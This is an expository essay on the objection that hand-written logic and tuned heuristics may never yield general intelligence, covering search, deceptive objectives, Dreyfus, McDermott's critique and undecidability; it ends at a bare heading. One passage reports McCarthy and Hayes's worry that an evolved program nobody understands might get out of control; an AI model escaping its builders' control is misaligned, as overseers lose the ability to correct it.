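# The objection that hand-designed logic and tuned heuristics may never reach general intelligence

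## What it means to build intelligence from logic and rules of thumb

In symbolic artificial intelligence, people write a program's knowledge in a formal language and give the program explicit rules for drawing conclusions from it. This was the leading approach to AI for most of the second half of the twentieth century. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025) recalls that, under its influence, linguists looked for the rules behind grammar, psychologists looked for the symbols and rules behind thought, and engineers encoded experts' knowledge as rules. Its main rival is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to data. Avigad, a logician who has spent his career on symbolic methods, places the decisive shift towards learning between 2011 and 2020.

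Many early AI researchers wanted to build general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including ones the builders did not foresee. They hoped to reach it by choosing a good language for knowledge and then adjusting rules of thumb until the program worked. One objection is that they assumed, without showing it, that such adjustments could produce a generally intelligent program. This objection applies only to their way of building machines and leaves open whether another way could produce general intelligence. Some philosophers have made a broader claim, based on Kurt Gödel's theorem on the incompleteness of formal systems of arithmetic, that no machine can match a human mind.

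### A knowledge base about birds

A symbolic formalism is a language with fixed rules in which a programmer writes what a program is to know, and from which the program derives conclusions. A standard example is first-order logic, which has symbols for individual things, for their properties and relations, and for "and", "not", "if ... then" and "for every". Suppose a programmer writes four lines in it:

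1. For every x, if x is a bird, then x flies.
2. For every x, if x is a penguin, then x is a bird.
3. For every x, if x is a penguin, then x does not fly.
4. Tweety is a bird.

In logical notation, the first line is ∀x (bird(x) → flies(x)). Together the lines form a knowledge base, the stored facts and rules from which a symbolic program reasons. If someone asks whether Tweety flies, the program substitutes "Tweety" for x in line 1 to get "if Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies". Line 4 states that Tweety is a bird, so the program adds the new statement that Tweety flies. A step that derives a new statement from stored ones by a fixed rule is called an inference.

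That step does not depend on what a bird is. *Intersymbolic AI* (Platzer, 2024) gives a similar example about the weather. If rain makes the road wet, and the road is not wet, then it is not raining, whatever exactly one means by rain or a wet road. Platzer would leave a neural network to judge whether the road in front of a camera is in fact wet. Because logic is neutral about subject matter, one formalism can serve for every subject, but somebody has to supply the knowledge of each.

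The difficulty begins when the programmer adds a fifth line, "Tweety is a penguin". Line 1 still implies that Tweety flies, but line 3 now implies that Tweety does not. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the whole knowledge base becomes useless. The programmer can change line 1 to "if x is a bird and x is not a penguin, then x flies". But then a program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird can no longer conclude that Tweety flies, because nothing in its knowledge base rules out that Tweety is a penguin. The rules have other exceptions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* mentions kiwis, and Platzer adds a penguin that has found a jet pack.

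Logicians responded with non-monotonic logics, in which, unlike in classical logic, a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. A program can use "birds typically fly" as a default, conclude that Tweety the bird flies, and withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that Tweety is a penguin. Platzer judges that these logics only partly relieve the problem and lack some of the strengths of classical logic.

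The remaining ingredient is the heuristic, a rule of thumb that tells a program which steps to try first or which to skip, without a guarantee of being right. Suppose a program has fifty thousand rules about animals and must work out whether Tweety flies. It could apply every rule to every animal until it reached an answer about Tweety. With a heuristic, it could instead start from the rules that end in "flies" or "does not fly", and among those try the rule about the narrowest group first, penguins before birds. This saves a great deal of work but gives the wrong answer about the penguin with the jet pack. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who thought that heuristics form "the integral core of human problem-solving processes".

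### What to represent, and how to find the answer

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) defines an entity as intelligent if it has an adequate model of the world, can answer a wide variety of questions from that model, can get more information when it needs it, and can act in the world as its goals demand and its physical abilities permit. The paper divides the problem of building such an entity into two parts. The epistemological part is to represent the world in a form from which the solutions to problems follow, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. In the bird example, the lines about birds and penguins belong to the epistemological part, and the advice to try penguins first belongs to the heuristic part.

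One of McCarthy and Hayes's axioms, for example, is about opening a safe. If a person has a key that fits the safe and is standing at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when the person opens it with the key. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant, and result(p, opens(sf, k), s) is the situation that follows when person p, in situation s, opens safe sf with key k. With enough axioms of this sort, and facts about who holds which key, one can prove that a certain series of actions will open the safe.

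McCarthy and Hayes imagined two programs that would use such axioms. A "reasoning program" has to find the series of actions and the proof for itself. A "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", only checks proofs that an experimenter gives it, and acts once a proof passes. The Missouri program needs only a good enough knowledge base, while the reasoning program also needs a way to search. They thought most AI research up to then had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

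McCarthy and Hayes presented the approach as a bet. They conceded that people may only think they use facts, and that there might be intelligent entities organised quite differently. They also described a way to create artificial intelligence without understanding intelligence, by mutating computer programs in a demanding simulated environment and letting intelligence evolve. They wrote that this had produced no substantial success by 1969 but might yet do so. It seemed dangerous to them, because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control. They preferred to understand intelligence first, which they found "more congenial" and thought likely to succeed sooner. Their only argument in this passage for "sooner" is the poor record of simulated evolution.

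### Why search needs heuristics

A reasoning program cannot simply try every possibility. Suppose a proof is 12 steps long and the program has 10 possible next steps at each point. There are then 10^12 candidate paths, and a computer that checks a million paths a second needs more than eleven days to go through them. If heuristics cut the choice to 2 steps at each point, 2^12, or 4,096, paths remain, and the same computer checks them in about four thousandths of a second.

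A search with B choices at each step and a depth of D steps has B^D paths, and this exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Heuristics lower B but not D. At 24 steps, the unguided search would take about 32 billion years and the guided one 17 seconds, but at 48 steps even the guided search would take nearly nine years. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon acknowledged that generating steps selectively usually postpones the explosion rather than preventing it.

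Heuristics can also discard a step that the proof needs. If only one path leads to the proof, and the heuristic keeps the right step 95 times in 100, the chance of keeping that path through 12 choices is about 54 per cent.

The Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic, provided the first striking evidence that the trade was worth making. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter in order. The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52, about half of them in under a minute each, on a machine that performed roughly 15,000 operations a second. The best exhaustive method they had devised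 would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

Much of this depended on the order of the problems, as a follow-up experiment showed. With the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. When Newell and colleagues erased those theorems, it failed to find a proof. When they restored only Theorem 2.03, it succeeded after fifteen minutes. They compared this to the way hints help people solve problems, which seems fair. But Whitehead and Russell also helped the program by arranging the theorems so that earlier ones could be used to prove later ones.

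Heuristics help only when a problem contains some pattern and the program can detect it and change its behaviour accordingly. Newell and Simon observed that if the solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no method of search could beat blind trial. School algebra has a great deal of pattern. To solve AX + B = CX + D, a program compares the equation with the target form, X = some number, and removes the differences one at a time. It subtracts CX from both sides, subtracts B, and divides by A − C. Every step leads towards the solution, and the search never branches. Newell and Simon called this technique means-ends analysis, and it was the core of their General Problem Solver, an early attempt to separate problem-solving methods from any particular subject.

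Chess has patterns too, but they are harder to write down. Programs of the 1970s sometimes examined a million branches for a move, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed much of the difference to stored knowledge, perhaps 50,000 patterns for play at master level. So improving a program's heuristics meant, in part, giving it more knowledge.

### Why anyone expected generality from symbols

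Newell and Simon's reason for thinking that a program made of symbols and heuristics could become general was the physical symbol system hypothesis, which is that a "physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and combines them into larger structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, meaning that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process, which the system can then carry out.

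"Necessary" means that analysis will show any system with general intelligence, human beings included, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system so that it shows general intelligence. Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, and within some limits of speed and complexity, the system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of the environment. Real situations include ones that nobody planned for, so this definition agrees with defining general intelligence as the ability to handle tasks the builders did not foresee. The standard does not require a program to pass for a human being. McCarthy and Hayes accepted Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes as human for half an hour, as sufficient proof of general intelligence,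 but thought that as a research goal it drew attention to superficial aspects of human behaviour.

Newell and Simon offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said they knew of no purely logical way to establish it. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of programs that played games, solved puzzles, scheduled work and handled some natural language. They supported necessity with work in psychology, where symbolic programs reproduced parts of human problem solving, and added that no rival theory was specific enough to compete. The programs are good evidence of competence in particular domains but weaker evidence of generality, since Newell and Simon counted few that worked at an expert level, and each had its own domain. Rivals have since appeared, and Avigad reports that neural models have replaced symbolic ones in cognitive science.

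The word "sufficient" also limits the hypothesis, which holds that some organisation of symbols would be generally intelligent. It includes no procedure for finding that organisation and does not favour organisations that people write by hand. Newell and Simon remarked that their definition bears a strong family resemblance to all general-purpose computers, so someone could accept the sufficiency claim and still doubt that programmers will ever find the right program by writing rules.

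### The build-and-patch cycle

The researchers' practice followed from McCarthy and Hayes's division. For the epistemological part, they chose a symbolic formalism and entered knowledge in it. For the heuristic part, they added heuristics so that the program found answers in reasonable time. Then they tested the program, looked for the cause of each failure, patched the knowledge or the heuristics, and tested again. The exception for penguins in line 1 was such a patch.

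McCarthy and Hayes proposed to test a program's beliefs by repeatedly comparing them with what people observe and know. Newell and Simon regarded every new program as an experiment, and thought that running it a few times and inspecting the code were usually enough to find the flaw and move on to the next attempt. They also noticed that this cycle of building and testing resembled, on a larger scale, the way many of the programs generated and checked candidate solutions. On that description, AI research is itself a search, with whole programs as the candidates and the researchers' judgement as the heuristic.

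In 1975 Newell and Simon saw no limit to where the cycle would lead, and thought progress depended mainly on how much money and labour went into it. McCarthy and Hayes had been less optimistic six years earlier, writing that several people had tried to design intelligence with human flexibility and none had had much success, even by their own definitions of intelligence. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) credits the programs of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s with many good ideas. But those programs tended to fail on cases the programmer had not anticipated, a weakness known as brittleness. Brittleness is the most important failure in a program meant to be general, and it is hard to test for because testers mostly try the cases they can think of.

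Geffner writes that it was natural to blame the programs' lack of knowledge. Some builders therefore narrowed the subject until they could write down everything relevant, which produced the expert systems of the period. Others treated their programs as demonstrations of abilities that the programs did not yet have. A few set out to write down all of common sense, as in the Cyc project, a task Platzer calls nearly infeasible. On Geffner's account, the field had reached an impasse by the 1980s, and much of it turned from hand-written programs for loosely defined problems to algorithms for precisely defined mathematical ones. The builders who kept the original aim mostly still blamed missing knowledge and tried again with a larger knowledge base.

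## The objection, premise by premise

The builders who tried again with larger knowledge bases took two things for granted: that a generally intelligent program existed among the programs they could write, and that adding and patching would lead them to it. In numbered steps, the objection runs as follows:

1. When builders choose a symbolic formalism and a kind of heuristic, they fix a design space, which is all the systems that anyone could build within that choice.
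2. They move through the design space by local search, which means that they make small changes to the current program and keep the ones that score better.
3. They will succeed only if the design space contains a generally intelligent design and that design is reachable. A reachable design is one that builders can arrive at through affordable changes, each of which looks like an improvement when they make it.
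4. Nothing in the method shows that there is such a design.
5. Therefore the builders have no assurance that the method will produce general intelligence, however long they keep at it.

The bird program's design space contains every set of sentences that anyone could write in first-order logic, about birds or anything else, combined with every rule for ordering the search. Builders can also move to a larger design space, as logicians did when they went from classical to non-monotonic logic, but the same question then arises about the larger space.

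The second premise describes what builders do, and Newell and Simon's account of research as a cycle of building and testing supports it. Bradshaw's *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats some inventions as the result of a heuristic search through a space of possible inventions, with the aeroplane as a main example. Builders sometimes scrap a program and start again, so local search describes most of their work but not all of it. Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise.

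### Absent, out of reach or too expensive

The builders' assumption could be false in three ways, and critics do not always make clear which one they mean.

The design space may contain no generally intelligent program, in which case work inside the formalism would be wasted, whatever its budget. Only a theoretical argument could establish that the space contains none, because nobody can inspect every program in it. A well-known counterargument, from universal computation, is that a formalism rich enough to express any computer program can express a generally intelligent one, if such a program is possible.

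Alternatively, the design may exist but be unreachable, because every route to it passes through programs that look worse than their predecessors. More money would not help, but a different search method might. The relevant evidence comes from projects that improved for a while and then stalled, and from experiments on search.

Or a series of improvements may lead all the way to the design but be too long for anyone to fund. To judge this, one would look at the hours of work each rule takes, the number of rules, and whether later rules take less work than earlier ones.

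If a team has entered a million rules and its program still fails on simple stories, the program may need another million, the first million may need to be organised differently, or no set of rules may be enough. A stalled project rarely settles which of these is true, because the team sees the same failures in each case.

### Getting stuck among 100 choices

Suppose a program is defined by 100 yes-or-no design choices, such as whether rules may have exceptions. There are 2^100 possible designs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Each design differs from 100 others by a single choice. If running a design on a fixed set of questions takes an hour, the builders can test all 100 in a little over four days.

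Now suppose that none of the 100 changes helps alone, and that the next improvement needs five of them at once. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five changes from 100, so at an hour each, the tests would take about 8,600 years. The builders would probably conclude that they had the best program available.

Real examples of such improvements are easy to find. To replace strict rules about birds with defaults, a programmer needs a notation for "typically" and an inference procedure that can use it. The program must also record which conclusions depend on which defaults, so that it can withdraw those conclusions, and choose between defaults that conflict. Someone also has to rewrite the old rules. If the programmer adds only the new notation, the program gets worse, because the old inference procedure cannot use it.

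Builders get stuck only if their choices interact. Suppose each choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the score, whatever the other choices are. The score is then w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, where each x is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is the value of choosing yes. The builders can test each choice once, keep the changes that help, and have the best of all 10^30 designs after 100 tests. So the second premise does not by itself imply that builders get stuck, and local search is an excellent method for some design spaces.

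In other spaces it can lead builders backwards. Suppose that five choices matter, and that the score depends on how many of the five the builders have set correctly:

| Correct settings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 60 | 58 | 56 | 54 | 52 | 90 |

A team that begins with two correct settings has 56 points. Correcting a third would lose it 2 points, and undoing one of the two would gain it 2. The team therefore undoes both and stops at 60 points, further from the best design than when it began. This score is a deceptive objective, a measure of progress that rises with steps away from the goal.

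If the team chooses its starting settings by coin toss and always makes the change that raises the score most, it reaches 90 points only when it starts with four or five correct settings. The chance of that is 6 in 32, or about 19 per cent. If a general design needed ten separate groups like this one, the chance of getting all ten right would be about one in 19 million.

These numbers apply to builders who know only their program's score, and real builders know more. If they can trace the program's failures to 10 of the 100 choices, there are only 252 ways to change five of them, which takes ten and a half days to test. It also helps if the program divides into parts that they can test separately. With 20 parts of five choices each, they need 32 tests per part, or 640 in all, which takes less than a month. Bradshaw likewise holds that an appropriate strategy can speed up the invention of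 something as complex as an aeroplane. So whether builders get stuck depends a great deal on whether they understand the failures and can test the parts separately.

### When a whole field uses the same score

*Case Study 2*, a chapter of Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), applies the idea of deception to AI research as a whole. They think that researchers choose what to pursue by apparent progress towards human-level AI, and that reviewers judge papers by performance and theoretical results. In the five-choice example, a reviewer would probably reject the program with four correct settings because it scores 52 when an older program scores 60, and it comes with no theorem. Other researchers would then never hear of the program, even though one more change would raise its score to 90.

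*Review Essay*, kingcnut's review of the book, illustrates the problem with a robot in a maze that takes any path that brings it closer to the exit. If the only way out first leads away from the exit, the robot stays in a dead end. Stanley and Lehman recommend that the field also judge work by criteria that do not refer to the objective.

Their chapter rests on an analogy, since they see no reason to think that the search for AI differs fundamentally from other kinds of innovation. Much of their argument therefore depends on how well their experiments with novelty search, which rewards a program for doing something new, carry over to a community of scientists. But the historian of science Thomas Kuhn held, in a lecture discussed in *Transformative research focus considered harmful*, that a discipline advances rapidly only when its members converge on similar theories. A field in which everyone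 tries something different may never complete even the 100 single tests. Kuhn's point is only about speed, though, and doesn't show that the route the members agree on leads to the goal.

### Turing's estimate of the labour

Before artificial intelligence had a name, Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to write a mind by hand. Turing (1950) would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits of storage to play his imitation game satisfactorily, at least against a blind man. That is half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty workers might finish the job in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At his rate, sixty workers would produce 60 × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years, or about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

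Three thousand years of one person's labour is a lot of work, but a government could have funded it. The condition that nothing goes into the wastepaper basket matters more than the total. It means that the workers already know what to write, so the estimate covers the typing but not the work of finding out what to type. If they threw away 99 digits for every one they kept, the job would take 300,000 years of labour.

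Turing wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that something like it would be easy to program. Educating the machine might then take about as much work as educating a human child.

In one version of Turing's child machine, the builders include a complete system of logical inference, and definitions and propositions fill most of the memory. Turing noticed that the choice among the many permitted steps distinguishes a brilliant reasoner from a poor one, although both may be sound. A teacher could supply some of the rules for choosing, and the machine could find others by itself. The builders thus keep the formalism but leave much of the work on knowledge and heuristics to the teacher and the machine.

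The objection also applies to Turing's child machine. Turing expected the first one to be poor, so the experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. The process is still local search, even though the searcher is intelligent. The child machine's advantage is that the experimenter has less to get right.

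Turing also assumed that there were plenty of solutions. He recommended a random element in learning because a searcher who tries possibilities in order may first meet an "enormous block without any solutions". Random trials work well if satisfactory forms of behaviour are common. Turing thought there were probably very many, but he gave no evidence, and the search time depends on their share of all the possibilities. If one candidate in a million is satisfactory, a random searcher needs a million trials on average. If it is one in 10^30, a searcher making a billion trials a second would need about 30 trillion years.

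### Whether early success is a sign of progress

Builders who could not prove that general intelligence was reachable could still point to their successes, and it was natural to see each new program as a step towards it.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had met this kind of reasoning in machine translation. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (1959), he called it unreasonable to aim for translation that was both fully automatic and high-quality, and criticised the projects that still did. He later gave the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus a name for the mistake, the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus, quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), defined it as the claim that work on computer intelligence has been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that any improvement counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first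 monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

The monkey gets closer to the moon with every branch, and its height correctly measures that progress, but the tree ends. Similarly, a rising score shows that builders are improving their program, but not where the improvements will stop.

Early success is still some evidence. Mitchell also applies the first-step fallacy to systems outside the symbolic tradition, and her examples of supposed first steps include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods remained limited to games such as chess, while GPT-3's successors went on to handle a far wider range of tasks. In 2021 the warning was fair in both cases, because the successes alone did not show how far either method would go. People can commit the fallacy even about a method that later turns out well.

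Slow progress is just as hard to interpret. In his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger wrote that Dreyfus took it as a sign of impenetrable barriers. A believer could take it as normal for a very hard problem. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus judged that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed. He called it a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for one that starts with impressive results in a limited domain and then stagnates as important phenomena resist its techniques. He added that the failure did not make this sort of AI impossible, and that nobody had proved it was.

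Dreyfus expected failure because he thought that common sense consists largely of know-how, such as a feel for what matters in a situation, and that spelling it out as a system of beliefs was "a hopeless task". For a long time he could not justify this suspicion, and he credits his brother with the missing argument, an account of how people acquire skills. Beginners at chess follow rules about features such as control of the centre. Grandmasters see almost at once what to do, and Dreyfus found no reason to suppose that they still use the beginners' rules. He compared that assumption to thinking that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be riding on invisible ones.

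This is a good argument against inferring that experts must be following hidden rules. But some set of rules might still produce equally good play, since a machine may do the same thing in a different way. The argument therefore removes one reason to think that the builders' space contains a general design, without showing that it contains none.

### McDermott's critique and the replies

The most searching debate took place among people who used logic themselves. In 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write down everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, and the small community that took up the work became known as logicists. Reichgelt (1987) lists Hayes, McCarthy and Drew McDermott of Yale among them, but McDermott then turned against the position. His *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) appeared in *Computational Intelligence* together with replies.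 One reply, *On McDermott's First Critique* (Israel, 1987), compares people who turn against a position they once held to the priest who leaves the Church and becomes more hostile to it than any atheist, but finds McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison.

The logicists held that a program needs a great deal of knowledge, and that people can and should write that knowledge down before they write the program. They also expected much of the reasoning to be deduction, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. McDermott came to doubt that most reasoning is deductive. One of his examples is working out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. A program needs to know about wire, holes, bending and how keys slip off, and it has to pick those facts out of everything else it knows and combine them.

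One defence of the logicist approach was to add a metatheory, a further set of axioms about how to use the first set. McDermott replied that if builders may write metatheories of any power they like, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all." The more freedom builders allow themselves, the more likely their design space is to contain a general design, but the harder that design is to find. Ten more yes-or-no choices multiply the number of designs by 1,024. Pure deduction narrows the search considerably but may exclude the design they want, while an unrestricted programming language excludes nothing and gives them no guidance.

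Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought that McDermott had not gone far enough. They pointed out that deduction neither proposes candidate solutions nor compares their merits. They also identified a hidden assumption in the logicist programme, that knowledge is additive, so facts about geometry and facts about materials will work together without special effort as long as people write both in logic. This is close to the favourable case among the 100 choices, where each change has a fixed value and local search always succeeds. Bobrow and Stefik thought the assumption was unrealistic, and said that other notations had disappointed builders in the same way because "it takes knowledge to add knowledge".

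They still trusted the build-and-patch cycle. Textbooks leave out much that experts find obvious, so the builders should make a program, let an expert work with it, and see what it lacks. They thought that writing down all the knowledge first, without testing it, was a retreat from scientific method. This is sensible advice for a system with a defined job, because an expert who can already do the job can point out the gaps. Nobody can do the same for general intelligence, because it includes tasks that no one has thought of yet.

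Carl Hewitt of MIT attacked the idea that a program's knowledge could be consistent. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, a draft reply, describes knowledge as many microtheories, which are small, idealised models such as a forecast of a company's sales. Each should be internally consistent, but they contradict one another. One microtheory may imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was safe on a certain day, and another that it was not, and deduction provides no way to decide between them. Organisations settle such conflicts by debate and negotiation.

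Hewitt also thought that the connections between subjects make it impossible to divide an organisation's knowledge into independent modules. If that holds for knowledge in general, builders cannot rely on the shortcut of testing 20 separate parts. He expected computer systems to need hundreds of thousands of microtheories to be useful in an organisation. Even 100,000 of them form about five billion pairs. Most pairs will be unrelated, but a person or program has to find the ones that are related. However, programmers could write procedures for debate and negotiation, so Hewitt's argument counts against a single consistent theory of the world, and much less against symbolic programs in general.

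Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of McDermott's criticism but found his conclusion too pessimistic. Doyle saw reasoning as something an agent does, well or badly. In his view, most valid deductions are a waste of time, and which ones are worth making depends on what the agent wants. One of two agents with the same beliefs may therefore be intelligent and the other stupid. Doyle proposed to formalise preferences and plans as well as beliefs, and to do so before programming, though he conceded that most known formal concepts seemed inadequate for this.

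In private notes titled *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy (1986) admitted that nobody had yet written down what people know independently of how they use it, because nobody had a sufficiently general formalism. He thought an adequate one for everyday physics would take years of work and probably "a touch of genius". He was more optimistic about particular problems. McDermott had used a puzzle about the death of a man called Fred against non-monotonic logic, and McCarthy's group had since produced two formalisms that solved it. McCarthy expected McDermott to come up with new puzzles, and perhaps one that would take years to solve. A run of solved puzzles is encouraging, but researchers would also see one if their approach made progress and still never reached general intelligence.

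His main answer was that logic was "the only game in town". He argued that critics could defeat the logicists only with a much better method, and he was willing to bet that anyone who tried to find one would end up reintroducing most of logic. Newell and Simon had similarly defended symbols by pointing to the lack of specific alternatives. A lack of alternatives is a reason to continue with a method, particularly when success would be very valuable, but it does not make success likely, since the only available method may still fail. The argument also depends on which rivals exist, and by 1992 Dreyfus could name neural networks as one. Their designers supply examples of inputs and correct outputs, and the network adjusts its own parameters to fit them.

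### Why "no guarantee" is weaker than "never"

The argument's conclusion is that builders have no assurance of success. It does not follow that the method will never work, because a design that nobody has shown to be reachable may still be reachable. Critics who want to conclude "never" would have to replace the fourth premise with a much stronger one, that the general design is absent, is out of reach or would take too many resources.

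The weaker conclusion, that success is not assured, also applies to nearly all ambitious research. Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence. Deep learning researchers, who train neural networks with many layers, also choose a design space and search it by making changes that improve a score. Training is itself a local search, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters. Its objective can also be deceptive. Mitchell describes networks that pick up accidental regularities in their training data, so they give correct answers for the wrong reasons and fail when the situation changes. If a lack of assurance were enough to reject hand-designed logic and tuned heuristics, it would also be enough to reject deep learning.

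A critic who singles out hand-written logic and tuned heuristics has to show that there is less reason to assume they can reach general intelligence than there is for other approaches. A known example can support such an assumption. Evolution produced human intelligence through a long series of changes, each of which left creatures able to survive, so at least one gradual process has reached the goal. Jeff Clune's proposal for algorithms that generate AI draws on this precedent. But evolution changed bodies and brains and did not write rules in logic, so its success is poor evidence about the designs open to people who write such rules. It is only somewhat better evidence about neural networks, which, as Mitchell notes, differ vastly from brains.

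A second kind of support would come from evidence that the work needed for each new ability does not fall as a program grows. Suppose a program needs 1,000 rules for its first subject. If every later subject takes half as many new rules as the one before, because the program can reuse what it has, the total stays below 2,000 however many subjects the builders add. If every subject takes another 1,000 rules, 10,000 subjects take ten million, and the program still fails on the next subject until somebody writes rules for that too. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum's knowledge principle, that a program's competence comes mainly from what it knows, gives builders a reason to add rules but no reason to expect later subjects to need fewer of them. The "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton is partly about this work, since it favours methods that improve with more computation over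 methods that need more human knowledge.

The amount of hand-work each new task takes is informative only if the tests are good. Mitchell points out that programs have beaten human scores on tests of "reading comprehension" without being able to comprehend text in general. Builders who choose their own tests are especially likely to be misled, because they can patch the program until it passes. If other people choose the tasks after the builders have stopped work, and the program handles more of them each year with less new hand-work, the builders have reason to think their next changes will take them further.

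## What mathematical results say about logic and search

A theorem could settle the matter sooner than testing. If someone proved that no knowledge base in first-order logic could make a program generally intelligent, there would be no point in adding more rules to one for that purpose. The objection would fail if a certain search were proved always to find a general design with a reasonable amount of computation. Nobody has proved either, but several results in logic and computer science come close enough to be worth examining.

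### No program can decide every question in first-order logic

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order logic is undecidable. No program can correctly determine, in finite time and for every sentence, whether the sentence is a theorem, meaning that it follows from the rules of logic alone. This limits every system that uses the full language because, as Levesque and Brachman (1985) point out in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a knowledge base implies an answer exactly when "if everything in the knowledge base is true, then so is the answer" is a theorem.

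No method can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is a theorem. To prove this, suppose first that a program H could tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that applies H to D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, running forever if H predicts that it stops and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. But for any program, a logician can write a first-order sentence that describes the program's starting state and rules of operation, and that is a theorem exactly when the program stops. A method for deciding every first-order sentence could therefore be used to tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

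A program can still confirm that a sentence is a theorem by listing all proofs one after another until it finds one for that sentence. If the sentence is not a theorem, the search may go on forever, and no one can tell from watching it whether a proof is about to appear.

The result rules out a program that accepts every question, always finishes and is always right. It does not show that none of the designs available to the builders is generally intelligent, because general intelligence does not require this kind of perfection. A program can stop after a minute and answer "unknown", as people do. Levesque and Brachman note that the same limit applies to English and to any other language at least as expressive as first-order logic.

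### What a language can express and how fast a program can reason in it

Builders can remove "for every" and "there is" from the language. A program can then decide every question, but nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Levesque and Brachman trace the difficulty to what people can leave unsaid in a language. In first-order logic, one can write that either Bill or George is Sue's parent without writing which. A program may then have to reason through both cases, and each further either-or fact can multiply the cases. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) give an example in which 30 either-or facts leave about a billion systems of equations to solve.

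An ordinary database lists each course with its department, and the program assumes that the list is complete and that different names stand for different courses. The program can therefore count rows to find out how many courses the computer science department offers. But nobody can record that a course belongs to one of two departments without specifying which. Levesque and Brachman conclude that any system that reasons automatically and correctly either is limited in what it can represent or has no limit on the effort its reasoning may take.

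Adding one operator to a description language can make reasoning in it much harder. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a simple notation for descriptions such as "a person each of whose children is a doctor". They wanted to determine whether one description covers everything that another covers. For a basic version of the notation, they found a method whose running time grows with the square of the descriptions' length. Then they added an operator that narrows "child" to, for example, "rich child" or "male child". The program must now be able to infer that if all of a man's children are rich, and all his rich children are doctors, then all his children are doctors. With that operator, the task is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables, for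 which nobody knows a fast method.

Brachman and Levesque called this jump a "computational cliff". They also tried two additions that seemed at least as dangerous, which together can express "a person with at least two grandchildren", and these caused no such jump. Builders who rely on intuition could easily make the wrong change. But Brachman and Levesque found the cliff with pencil and paper, before anyone had filled a knowledge base that depended on the harmful addition, so theory can spare builders some trial and error.

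Levesque and Brachman preferred to restrict the language until reasoning was reliably fast. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, argued that this destroys the generality the system was meant to have. They had worked with NIKL, one such restricted system. When its users could not define a concept in the language, they had to enter it as an undefined term, and the program could not work out where that term belonged. If "cat" is undefined, the program will not recognise an exact description of a cat unless the description includes the word "cat". Doyle and Patil preferred to keep the full language and accept that the program would miss some conclusions.

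For a program meant to be general, the case against restricting what its logic can express is stronger, because its builders cannot know which distinctions an unforeseen task will need. But without such a restriction, there is no guarantee of an answer in time, and the builders again depend on heuristics.

### Writing down what does not change

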